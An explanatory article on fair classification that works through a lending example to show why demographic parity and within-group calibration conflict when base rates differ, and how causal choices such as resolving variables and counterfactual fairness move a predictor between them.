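# The trade-off between demographic parity and calibration in fair classification, and how causal choices move a predictor along it

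## What do demographic parity and calibration ask of a classifier?

Predictions about people help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical treatment or bail, and fair classification studies whether those predictions treat social groups acceptably. Demographic parity and calibration are two of the best known of the dozens of statistical conditions that researchers have proposed for a fair predictor. Demographic parity requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Calibration requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. No score can meet both conditions when the outcome is more common in one group than in another.

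Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay a loan. Sex is the *protected attribute*, the group characteristic on which the lender must not discriminate (in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it). We write it as A, with A = 0 for men and A = 1 for women. The outcome Y is 1 for anyone who would repay. The *base rate* is the share of a group with Y = 1, so it is 60% for men and 40% for women, and the base-rate gap is 20 percentage points.

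The lender cannot see Y in advance. It sees features X, such as education and salary, and computes from them a *score* S between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability of repayment. To get a yes or no, the *decision* Ŷ, it picks a *threshold* and approves everyone whose score lies above it. The right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, imagine a default that costs six times what a repaid loan earns, which would put the break-even score at 6/7, or about 0.86. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simpler. Suppose the lender's features sort its applicants like this:

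| Score | Men | Men who would repay | Women | Women who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

### Demographic parity

A predictor satisfies demographic parity when it is statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that learning someone's score tells you nothing about their sex. For a decision this comes down to equal approval rates:

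P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

Demographic parity is a stronger condition for a score, because the whole distribution of S must match across the groups. A score that meets this condition gives equal approval rates at any threshold, provided the lender uses the same threshold for everyone.

The score in the table fails demographic parity. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 70 men and 40 women, a parity gap of 0.30. The mean score is 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, so the gap in scores is 0.20. Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions can widen or narrow the gap, so it matters whether a reported gap is measured on scores or on decisions.

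The lender could get parity by ranking men and women separately, then giving the top half of each list a score of 0.7 and the bottom half 0.3. It would then approve 50 men and 50 women, and the gap would be zero at every threshold. A common objection to methods like this is that they explicitly use each applicant's sex.

Demographic parity constrains only the proportion of each group that the lender approves. The lender could choose its 50 men by score and its 50 women at random, and the approval rates would still be equal. About 40 of those men and 20 of those women would repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the same problem in hiring, where a company selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, at equal rates. The carelessly selected group ends up with a poor track record, which seems to justify treating it worse next time.

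### Calibration, sufficiency and predictive parity

A score is calibrated within groups when, for every score s and every group a that has people with that score,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

The score in the table is calibrated. Among applicants with a score of 0.8, 48 of 60 men and 16 of 20 women would repay, which is 80% of each group. In the other two rows, the repayment rate also matches the score for both men and women. Calibration is a property of sets of applicants, so it doesn't establish that any particular applicant with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of repaying.

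The half-and-half score from the parity example is calibrated for the population as a whole but not for men or women separately. Of the 100 people with a score of 0.7, 70 would repay, and of the 100 with a score of 0.3, 30 would. Among those scored 0.7, though, 40 of the 50 men and 30 of the 50 women would repay, and among those scored 0.3, 20 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women would. So the half-and-half score meets parity but fails calibration within each group, while the table's score does the reverse.

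A calibrated score can also be a poor one. If the lender ignored every feature except sex and gave each man 0.6 and each woman 0.4, the scores would be perfectly calibrated within groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve all the men and none of the women.

*Sufficiency* is a slightly weaker condition. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, whatever that rate is:

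P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1).

Sufficiency means that Y is independent of A given S. Suppose the lender halves all the scores in the table, to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Repayment rates at those scores are still 80%, 60% and 20% for both men and women, so sufficiency still holds. But the scores are no longer calibrated, because 80% of the people with a score of 0.4 repay. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that any score satisfying sufficiency becomes calibrated within groups if each value s is replaced by the outcome rate at s. The same replacement works for every group because the outcome rate at s is the same in each.

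The difference matters for scores that are not probabilities. The same chapter examines 2003 US credit scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for about 174,000 people. It finds that non-default rates at each score are reasonably similar across four racial and ethnic groups. These scores come close to satisfying sufficiency, and relabelling them would make them roughly calibrated.

The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines "calibration" by the equation given here for sufficiency. She reserves *predictive parity* for decisions, while Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use that term for scores as well.

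For a yes-or-no lending decision, predictive parity means that the same share of approved men and women repay, and that the same share of refused men and women would have repaid. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) requires both conditions, while Chouldechova requires only the one about positive decisions. A calibrated score doesn't guarantee predictive parity. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves 70 men, of whom 54 repay (77%), and 40 women, of whom 28 repay (70%). The rates differ even though the score is calibrated, because the approved applicants scored either 0.8 or 0.6, and most of the approved men scored 0.8 but only half of the approved women did.

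If the lender raises the threshold to 0.7, only people with a score of 0.8 get loans, and 80% of them repay in both groups. Of the people it refuses, 12 of 40 men and 24 of 80 women would have repaid, which is 30% each. Predictive parity now holds, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. In general, a single threshold breaks it, even when the score equals the true probability. Benger and Ligett work out how to restore it with the smallest loss by deciding some borderline cases at random. But if a score satisfies demographic parity, so does any decision that applies the same threshold to both groups.

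### Why people want one or the other

The case for demographic parity rests on the view that a recorded difference between groups can itself be unjust. Lending is a standard example. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, note that women tend to do worse in credit scoring partly because they have lower incomes on average. If the pay gap is unjust, a lender that carries it over into loan decisions extends the injustice. On this view, 60 and 40 are accurate figures, but predictions should not reproduce the gap between them because it should not exist.

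The figures may also be inaccurate. In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi study datasets in which the recorded outcome is wrong at different rates in different groups. If a bank recorded women's late payments more strictly than men's, some of the 60 women recorded as defaulters would not actually have defaulted. This is a problem for calibration too, because a score that matches a distorted record reproduces the distortion.

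One can defend demographic parity without either ground by holding that the groups have an equal claim to the good in question. *Philosophy*, a chapter of Hilde Weerts's online course book, explains that measuring fairness as demographic parity assumes each group is equally deserving on average, regardless of the actual outcomes. How plausible that is depends a great deal on the setting. Chouldechova finds parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to motivate for predictions of reoffending, and she leaves it out of her analysis. Parity is also popular because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically.

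People who favour calibration think of a score as information. A loan officer who reads 0.8 on an application should not need to check the applicant's sex to know what the number means. She would need to with the half-and-half score, because 0.7 means 80% for a man and 60% for a woman. An officer who noticed this would have a reason to mark women down. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* summarises a version of this argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who holds that a predictor treats individuals differently because of their group if the same score has different evidential import for two groups. Educational testers have long had a similar standard, called freedom from predictive bias.

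Calibration is also compatible with accuracy. The best possible score, the true probability of Y given everything the lender knows, is calibrated within every group that the lender's data can identify. Ordinary training is meant to approximate that score, so it often produces calibration without any deliberate effort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a random forest, a standard model, to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida. With no fairness constraint, its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. The researchers conclude that requiring sufficiency may change current practice very little.

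Calibration may not ensure that a score means the same thing for every group. The philosopher Lily Hu argued in 2025 (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the argument) that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate. Among people who score 0.8, for example, 80% of men and 80% of women might repay, but 90% of married women and 70% of unmarried women. The objection seems right, but it supports only a more modest claim for calibration, not its rejection: one can still require it for whichever groups one has reason to protect.

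Calibration became a subject of public debate in 2016, when the news site ProPublica said that COMPAS, a score US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, was biased against black defendants. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated. ProPublica had relied on a third criterion, equal error rates. Chouldechova recounts that, by ProPublica's count, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The formal version of this criterion, *equalized odds*, requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The lender's rule at 0.5 fails it too, because it approves 90% of the men who would repay but 70% of the women who would.

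### A causal vocabulary

All of these criteria are properties of the joint distribution of A, S and Y, so anyone with a table of those variables can check them, but the table does not show how the base-rate gap came about. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard this as an inherent limitation of the criteria, since the same disparity can come from a spiteful decision-maker or from inequality elsewhere in society. According to Plečko and Bareinboim, the prediction contains no information about the protected attribute under demographic parity, while under predictive parity it captures all the variation that the attribute brings into the outcome. This contrast raises the question of which causal pathways carry that variation from the attribute to the outcome.

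A *causal graph* is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Plečko and Meinshausen use a small one with four variables: sex, education, salary and repayment of a loan. Let the arrows be these:

- sex → education
- sex → salary
- education → salary
- education → repayment
- salary → repayment

Education, salary and repayment are *descendants* of sex, because a path of arrows leads from sex to each of them. Education and salary are also *mediators*, because sex influences them and they influence repayment. A *confounder* is associated with the protected attribute without being caused by it. The graph has none, but age would be one if the men who apply happened to be older than the women and older people repaid more reliably. Some of the difference in repayment between men and women would then be caused by age rather than sex.

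Behind each arrowhead stands a *structural equation*, a rule that computes a variable from its direct causes and a noise term U for everything else. With education in years and salary in thousands of dollars, a made-up pair might be

education = 14 − 2A + U₁

salary = 10 + 2 × education − 3A + U₂.

An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(education = 16) gives everyone 16 years of schooling and recomputes their salaries. This differs from selecting people who already have 16 years, because in this model they are disproportionately men and their salaries are higher partly because of sex. The intervention doesn't change the mix of men and women.

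A *counterfactual value* is what a variable would have been for a particular person under an intervention. For example, a woman might have 13 years of education and a salary of 35. The equations give 12 years of education for a woman with no noise, so her U₁ is 1. They give a salary of 33 for a woman with 13 years of education, so her U₂ is 2. If we keep both noise terms, since they stand for whatever is particular to her, and set A to 0, her education becomes 15 years and her salary 42. No data can confirm the salary of 42, because nobody observes her as a man, and Plečko and Meinshausen state that the assumption connecting the two worlds can't be verified empirically.

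Her actual and counterfactual salaries differ by $7,000, of which $3,000 comes through the arrow from sex to salary and $4,000 through education. A lender who considered the difference in education legitimate would treat education as a resolving variable, keeping her at 13 years of education and giving her a counterfactual salary of $38,000.

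## Why can no score meet both when base rates differ?

Neither the lender's calibrated score nor its half-and-half score met both demographic parity and sufficiency, and no other score could. Demographic parity requires that the same share of men and women get each score, and sufficiency requires that men and women with the same score repay at the same rate. A group's overall repayment rate is the average of the rates at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score. If a score met both requirements, the rates and weights would be the same for men and women, so their overall repayment rates would be the same too. But 60% of the men would repay and only 40% of the women, so no such score exists.

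In symbols, for each group a,

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₛ P(S = s | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a).

Parity removes a from the first factor and sufficiency removes it from the second, so the base rate can't depend on a.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give a more general proof in *Classification*. Writing ⊥ for "is independent of" and | for "given", they apply a standard rule of probability called contraction:

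A ⊥ S and A ⊥ Y | S ⟹ A ⊥ (S, Y) ⟹ A ⊥ Y.

If the score gives no information about sex (demographic parity), and the outcome gives no further information about sex once you know the score (sufficiency), then the score and outcome together give no information about sex. The outcome alone therefore gives none either, so base rates must be equal. The proof also covers outcomes with more than two values. Besides parity, it assumes only sufficiency, so relabelling the scores doesn't remove the conflict. Calibration implies sufficiency, so it conflicts with parity too when base rates differ.

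Equal base rates are the one exception, and even then a calibrated score may fail parity. Suppose half of each group would repay, but the lender knows much more about the men. It might score half the men 0.9 and half 0.1, and give every woman 0.5. These scores could be perfectly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.6 would approve half the men and no women.

The proof applies to a single predictor, so a calibrated score can still lead to decisions that satisfy parity. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women repay their loans, and that half the men score 0.9 and half 0.3, while half the women score 0.6 and half 0.2. A lender that approves everyone scoring above 0.5 would approve half of each group. These decisions satisfy parity but not calibration, because 90% of the approved men repay and only 60% of the approved women do.

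### A different conflict, over error rates

People often confuse this result with a better-known one from the COMPAS dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and independently Chouldechova, showed that calibration or predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. Their results don't involve demographic parity. Suppose the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, for men and women alike. It approves 56 men, of whom 48 repay (86%), and 44 women, of whom 32 repay (73%). The error rates are equal, but approved men are more likely to repay than approved women.

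A perfect predictor would satisfy both calibration and equal error rates, because it makes no errors in either group. It would still violate parity, because it would approve 60 men and 40 women. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) works through all three pairs of criteria for unequal base rates. Sufficiency and equal error rates can hold together only for a perfect score, and parity and equal error rates only for a score that carries no information about the outcome. No score can satisfy both parity and sufficiency. Better data can therefore ease the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but it can't remove the one between calibration and parity.

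### How far a score must miss

A calibrated score misses parity by a fixed amount. At each score s, a share s of the group has the outcome, so averaging over the group gives

E[S | A = a] = Σₛ s × P(S = s | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | A = a).

A calibrated score's mean in each group equals that group's base rate, an identity that Benger and Ligett also use. For our lender, every calibrated score must therefore average 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, a gap of 0.20. This holds for both the score in the table and the crude one based on sex alone.

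To extend this to other scores, we need a measure of miscalibration. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, use the average distance between a person's score and the actual outcome rate among people in their group with that score:

calₐ = E[ |S − P(Y = 1 | S, A = a)| given A = a ].

A group's mean score can't differ from its base rate by more than calₐ, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the mean but not in calₐ. Applying this to both groups gives

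|base-rate gap − mean-score gap| ≤ cal₀ + cal₁.

If the lender wants equal mean scores, the two calibration errors must add up to at least 0.20. If the lender accepts a gap of 0.05 between the mean scores, the errors must add up to at least 0.15. The half-and-half score is off by 0.10 for everyone, so its two errors add up to exactly 0.20, the minimum for equal mean scores.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a score's calibration error is small whenever its prediction loss is close to the best achievable from the features and the protected attribute together. For squared error and two groups of equal size, if the score's loss is within 0.0001 of the best, their bound limits each group's calibration error to about 0.028. Our lender's mean-score gap would then be at least 0.14. For comparison, the score in the table has a squared error of 0.172 and the half-and-half score has 0.210.

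Miscalibration can sometimes be harmless, as when the lender halved every score and everyone could still interpret the numbers in the same way. Under exact parity, though, some of it can't be harmless. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the base-rate gap is

Let S be the score, Y the outcome and A the group. Under demographic parity, S has the same distribution in both groups, so the difference in base rates, P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1), equals Σₛ P(S = s) × [P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1)]. If the score is also calibrated within each group, people with the same score have the same probability of Y = 1 in either group, so every term in the sum is zero. The base rates must then be equal, so no score can meet both criteria when they differ.

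So among people with the same score, the two groups' outcome rates must differ by at least the base-rate gap, on average over scores. For the half-and-half score, they differ by 20 percentage points at both 0.7 and 0.3, which is again the minimum.

The difference can be larger. Suppose the lender approves 50 men at random and, knowing exactly which women would repay, approves 50 women on that basis. Then 60% of approved men and 80% of approved women repay, while 60% of refused men and none of the refused women would have repaid. The average difference is 40 points, twice the minimum.

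### The price in accuracy

Parity also costs accuracy, and a similar argument gives a lower limit on the cost. If 60 of 100 men would repay and the lender approves 50, at least 10 of its decisions about men are wrong. If it approves 50 women when 40 would repay, at least 10 of those decisions are wrong too. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and its approval rate, so for any decision

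error rate for men + error rate for women ≥ |base-rate gap − parity gap|.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a version of this without the absolute value and with both gaps taken as positive. The version above follows from one of the paper's lemmas. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 20% under exact parity, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A parity gap of 5 percentage points lowers the minimum sum to 15%.

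A lender with perfect foresight could reach the 20% minimum by refusing 10 men who would repay and approving 10 women who would default. A real lender makes many more mistakes because its features predict repayment imperfectly. The half-and-half score gives an error rate of 30% in each group, for a sum of 60%. The original score, with a threshold of 0.5, gives 22% for men and 24% for women, for a sum of 46%.

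The bound weights both groups equally whatever their size, as Zhao and Gordon point out. Overall accuracy can therefore remain high even when achieving parity causes many errors in a small group. If women were 5% of applicants, a lender with perfect foresight could achieve parity by misclassifying only women. Its overall error rate would be 1%, but its error rate among women would be 20%.

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, a standard dataset from the 1994 US census, where the task is to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a neural network alongside a second one that tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and penalised the first when the second succeeded. They then varied the weight of this penalty:

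| Penalty weight | Parity gap | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 |

Removing most of the gap raised overall error by less than one percentage point. A much heavier penalty added another 3.5 points and barely reduced the gap further. The sums are all well above the theoretical minimum, which is 0.165 for the middle row, so this bound is a poor estimate of how much error parity will add in practice.

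More recently, Matsui Smola and Smola derived the best possible trade-off between predictive signal and fairness for learned features. The further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same signal.

### The conflict in bits

Information theory offers another way to measure the conflict. The *mutual information* I(A; S) is the number of bits that the score reveals about the protected attribute. It is zero exactly when parity holds. Similarly, I(A; Y | S), the information that the outcome adds about the attribute once the score is known, is zero exactly when sufficiency holds. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, use these quantities to measure how far a predictor departs from each criterion. Their equations imply that

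I(A; S) + I(A; Y | S) = I(A; Y) + I(A; S | Y).

The term I(A; Y) is the information that the outcome carries about the attribute. Hertweck and Räz call it the *legacy* term because the choice of predictor can't change it. The last term measures the departure from equalized odds and can't be negative, so the departures from parity and sufficiency sum to at least the legacy term.

In our example, the legacy term is about 0.029 bits. The calibrated score in the table departs from parity by about 0.125 bits and satisfies sufficiency. The half-and-half score satisfies parity and departs from sufficiency by about 0.035 bits.

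Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, further divide the legacy term into two parts. The first is information about the attribute that the outcome and the prediction share, which counts towards the parity departure. The second is information about the attribute that is in the outcome but not in the prediction, which counts towards the sufficiency departure. Changing the predictor moves information between the two parts without changing their total. If equalized odds holds exactly, the first part is the whole parity departure and the second is the whole sufficiency departure, so reducing one departure increases the other by the same amount.

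Hamman and Dutta trained neural networks on the Adult dataset with different fairness penalties. The total was 0.037 bits throughout. With a penalty for violating parity, 0.012 bits were in the shared part and 0.024 in the other (the figures are rounded). With a penalty for violating predictive parity, the split was 0.026 and 0.011. When they penalised violations of parity, predictive parity and equalized odds together, all 0.037 bits were in the second part, which counts toward the violation of predictive parity. A network that gave everyone the same prediction would produce the same figures, so this last result is less impressive than it may look.

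### What it means to be between the two

A score lies between the two criteria if its mean-score gap is more than zero but less than the base-rate gap, which is 0.20 for our lender. Such a score does not strictly meet either criterion. It fails parity because the group means differ, and it fails calibration because at least one group's mean differs from its base rate. It has a smaller gap than a calibrated score, in exchange for some miscalibration. Hertweck and Räz consider it an open question what partly satisfying a fairness criterion means philosophically, and whether it is desirable.

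We can learn little about a predictor from its gap alone. Each of the following scores has a mean-score gap of 0.10, halfway between the gaps the two criteria require. Decisions use a threshold of 0.5, and each cell lists the figure for men, then for women.

| Score | Calibration error | Approved, out of 100 | Wrong decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 for every man, 0.45 for every woman | 0.05, 0.05 | 100, 0 | 40, 40 |
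| Original scores, minus 0.05 for men and plus 0.05 for women | 0.05, 0.05 | 70, 40 | 22, 24 |
| Original scores, plus 0.10 for women only | 0, 0.10 | 70, 40 | 22, 24 |
| Original scores, halved for everyone | 0.30, 0.20 | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |

The score based on sex alone has the same calibration errors as the one below it, but it gives every man the same value. Adding 0.10 to the women's scores confines all the miscalibration to women. Halving the scores shrinks the mean-score gap only by changing the scale. The two scores in the middle rows have half the original gap, but the same people are approved, so the gap in approval rates is still 0.30.

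Very different decisions can also satisfy parity. The lender could approve 10 men and 10 women, or 90 of each. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) finds that the decision rules with the best available trade-offs all apply a threshold to each group, but many pairs of thresholds are worse than some other pair on both fairness and performance. Adding more fairness tests doesn't rule out every difference between the groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' features are distributed differently, then for any finite list of comparisons on which the groups match, there is another on which they differ.

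Choosing a point between demographic parity and calibration therefore involves deciding which group differences the score should keep, as well as how large a gap to allow. Plečko and Bareinboim propose selecting these differences by asking which causal pathways may legitimately carry them into the prediction.

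## What is a resolving variable?

A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) introduced the term to separate acceptable differences between groups from unacceptable ones. If a lender treats education as resolving, its predictions may reflect the difference in education between men and women.

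The definition combines a factual claim, that the variable is a descendant of the protected attribute in the causal graph, with a moral claim, that the attribute's influence on the variable is acceptable. No dataset can establish the moral claim. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of physical strength. A company hiring for a physical job might treat strength as resolving and accept that it will hire more men. Even with the same causal graph, a coach recruiting students for an athletics training programme might not want to give men that advantage, so strength would not be resolving.

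A predictor exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Suppose the lender treats education, but not salary, as resolving. A score that uses both exhibits unresolved discrimination because of the path sex → salary → score. Using education alone would avoid this, but the lender would lose whatever else salary reveals about repayment.

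Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint because it treats every path from the protected attribute as suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it. They also describe a benevolent viewpoint, which accepts all paths except those through designated proxies, such as a person's name.

### The Berkeley admissions case

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) calculated that 277 more women would have got in if the university had admitted men and women at the same rate.

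They then tried to find the departments responsible but could not. Of the 85 departments they could test, four had a statistically significant bias against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women, and six had one against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. Women made up almost two-thirds of applicants to English but only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women applying to each department by that department's overall admission rate, then added up the results. Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than this calculation predicted.

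Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give figures for the six largest departments (their counts imply the women's share of applicants):

| Department | Women applying | Women's share of applicants | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 25 | 4% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 593 | 65% | 34% | 37% |
| D | 375 | 47% | 35% | 33% |
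| E | 393 | 67% | 24% | 28% |
| F | 341 | 48% | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 1,835 | 41% | 30% | 45% |

If each department had admitted its female applicants at its rate for men, about 30% of the women would have got in, which is the share that actually did. On this calculation, the whole gap comes from the choice of department.

This calculation is an average, so it hides differences between departments. Department A admitted about 22 more women than it would have at the men's rate, while C and E together admitted about 34 fewer, though the differences at C and E could be due to chance. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that the average effect can be zero even when one department favours men and another favours women.

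Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether department choice is resolving. One could argue, as Plečko and Meinshausen suggest, that everyone is free to choose a department. But people's choices may reflect discrimination. Bhadane and colleagues note that Bickel's team found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committee and attributed the disparity to societal biases. The answer may also depend on whose conduct is being judged. A department has little control over who applies to it, but a university can decide how many places each department offers.

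Even if department choice is resolving, comparing men and women within departments can be misleading. The statistician William Kruskal objected that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both choice of department and admission. The women and men applying to a department might then differ in ways that affect admission. Bhadane and colleagues allow for such a factor and conclude that the available data are not enough to determine whether admissions were fair.

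### From no resolving variables to all of them

The choice of resolving variables determines which statistical criterion a predictor meets. Plečko and Meinshausen show this for predictors built from *adapted data*, in which they have replaced each non-resolving variable with the value it would have had in the baseline group. They consider four simple cases:

| Causal graph | Resolving variable | Criterion |
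|---|---|---|
| A → X → Y | None | Demographic parity |
| A → Y → X | None | Demographic parity |
| A → Y → X | Y | Equalized odds |
| A → X → Y | X | Sufficiency, under two conditions |

With no resolving variables, adaptation removes all of the attribute's influence on the features. The adapted features then have the same distribution in both groups, so any prediction computed from them satisfies demographic parity. Parity holds even if the adapted values are wrong for particular individuals, because it depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group.

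The result assumes that the protected attribute has no causes in the graph and shares no causes with the other variables. With a confounder such as age, scores can still differ between the groups, because changing an applicant's sex does not change their age. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly describe blocking every path of arrows as only a causal analogue of demographic parity.

Treating the outcome as resolving means accepting the true outcomes as fair. In the graph A → Y → X, the features are effects of the outcome, as test results are effects of a disease. Once we know whether someone has the disease, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their test result. Any prediction based only on the result therefore satisfies equalized odds, meaning it has the same error rates in each group. The prediction can still fail sufficiency, as it did for the earlier lender with equal error rates.

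If all the features are resolving in the graph A → X → Y, adaptation leaves the data unchanged. The predictor is then an ordinary one with no fairness constraint, and it satisfies sufficiency under two conditions:

- The score equals the true probability of the outcome given the features, S(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x).
- The protected attribute affects the outcome only through the features.

Together, these imply that

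P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) = S(x).

When we average over the people in each group with a score of s, we find that a share s of them has the outcome. So the score is calibrated as well as sufficient (Plečko and Meinshausen use "calibration" to mean sufficiency).

Both conditions can easily fail. Suppose the lender records education and salary but bases its score on education alone, so the score does not equal the true probability given all the features. In the made-up salary equation from earlier, women earn $3,000 less than men with the same education. If people with lower salaries repay less often, women will repay less often than men with the same score.

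Sex may also affect repayment through something the lender doesn't record, such as job security. Among people with identical records, 80% of men and 70% of women might repay. If there are equal numbers of each, the best score from those records is 0.75, which is too low for men and too high for women. Adding sex as an input would fix the calibration, but the score would then depend directly on the protected attribute. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore claim only that calibration *can* be achieved when every feature is resolving.

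A lender that treats only some features as resolving ends up between demographic parity and calibration. For example, if education is resolving and salary is not, adaptation removes the $3,000 of the salary gap that comes directly from sex and keeps the $4,000 that comes through education.

### Partly resolving variables

Some variables reflect both acceptable and unacceptable influences. Plečko and Meinshausen discuss prior convictions, which courts use to predict reoffending. Race might affect convictions partly through policing, because people who experience more policing may be convicted more often for the same conduct. We might want to remove the influence along race → policing → convictions but keep the one along race → convictions. We couldn't do this by classifying convictions as resolving, which would keep both influences, or as non-resolving, which would remove both.

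The solution is to choose separately for each arrow. For every variable, Plečko and Meinshausen list the direct causes whose unfair influence they want to remove. When they recompute the variable, they use adapted values for those causes and the original values for the rest. The list is empty for a resolving variable and includes every direct cause for a non-resolving one. For convictions, the list contains only policing.

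The woman from the earlier loan example, who has 13 years of education and a salary of $35,000, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the lender accepts the direct arrow from sex to salary, perhaps because it thinks the arrow reflects the hours people choose to work. It rejects the arrow from sex to education, because it thinks schools held girls back. Here are her adapted values under four different choices:

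| What the lender accepts | Education (years) | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Education and salary both resolving | 13 | $35,000 |
| Only education resolving | 13 | $38,000 |
| Only the arrow from sex to salary | 15 | $39,000 |
| Nothing | 15 | $42,000 |

The lender can't get a salary of $39,000 by labelling whole variables as resolving or not. If salary is resolving, it stays at $35,000, and if it isn't, the direct effect of sex disappears.

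Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging every path from the protected attribute to the prediction would be more comprehensive, but they consider it tedious in practice and think that resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases. The loan graph has only three paths from sex to repayment, but a large graph can have too many to consider one by one.

Plečko and Bareinboim instead group the paths into direct, indirect and spurious effects, and ask which belong in the *business-necessity set*, the set of permitted influences. For the COMPAS data, they imagine a court that rules out the direct and indirect effects of race but allows the spurious effect, which comes through age and sex. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary.

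In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), a hypothetical judge allows the use of age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not juvenile offences or gender. Race doesn't cause age, so age can't be a resolving variable under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition. A business-necessity set can include age, which makes such a set useful when groups differ in ways that the protected attribute did not cause.

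### Is counterfactual fairness the same as demographic parity?

When no variable is resolving, the natural requirement for an individual is *counterfactual fairness*, which means that a person's prediction would have been the same if their protected attribute had been different. Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Rosenblatt and Witter argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that it adds little to demographic parity, a much simpler group criterion. Silva disagrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

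Both sides agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest graphs. Suppose the background factors behind people's features have the same distribution among men and women. If all the women had been men, their predictions would have had the same distribution as the men's. Under counterfactual fairness, the women's predictions would not have changed, so the two groups' actual predictions must have the same distribution.

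This can fail in other graphs. A score based only on age is counterfactually fair if sex doesn't affect age, but it violates parity if the men who apply are older than the women. Silva adds that versions of counterfactual fairness that permit some paths have no simple connection to parity. In the Berkeley example, any gap in admission rates would be unfair under the basic version, while a version that permits the path through department choice would allow gaps that arise from that choice.

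The main disagreement is about whether parity implies counterfactual fairness. The lender that approves 50 men by score and 50 women at random satisfies parity, but a man with a high score, who is certain to get a loan, would have had only a 50% chance as a woman.

Rosenblatt and Witter's proof avoids such cases by choosing the causal model. They treat the original prediction as an estimate of a background trait that is independent of the protected attribute, and then predict that trait. For our lender, the trait would be whether it approved the person. Changing someone's sex in this model does not change the trait, so the decision stays the same. Silva objects that a quantity defined for mathematical convenience need not correspond to any real cause.

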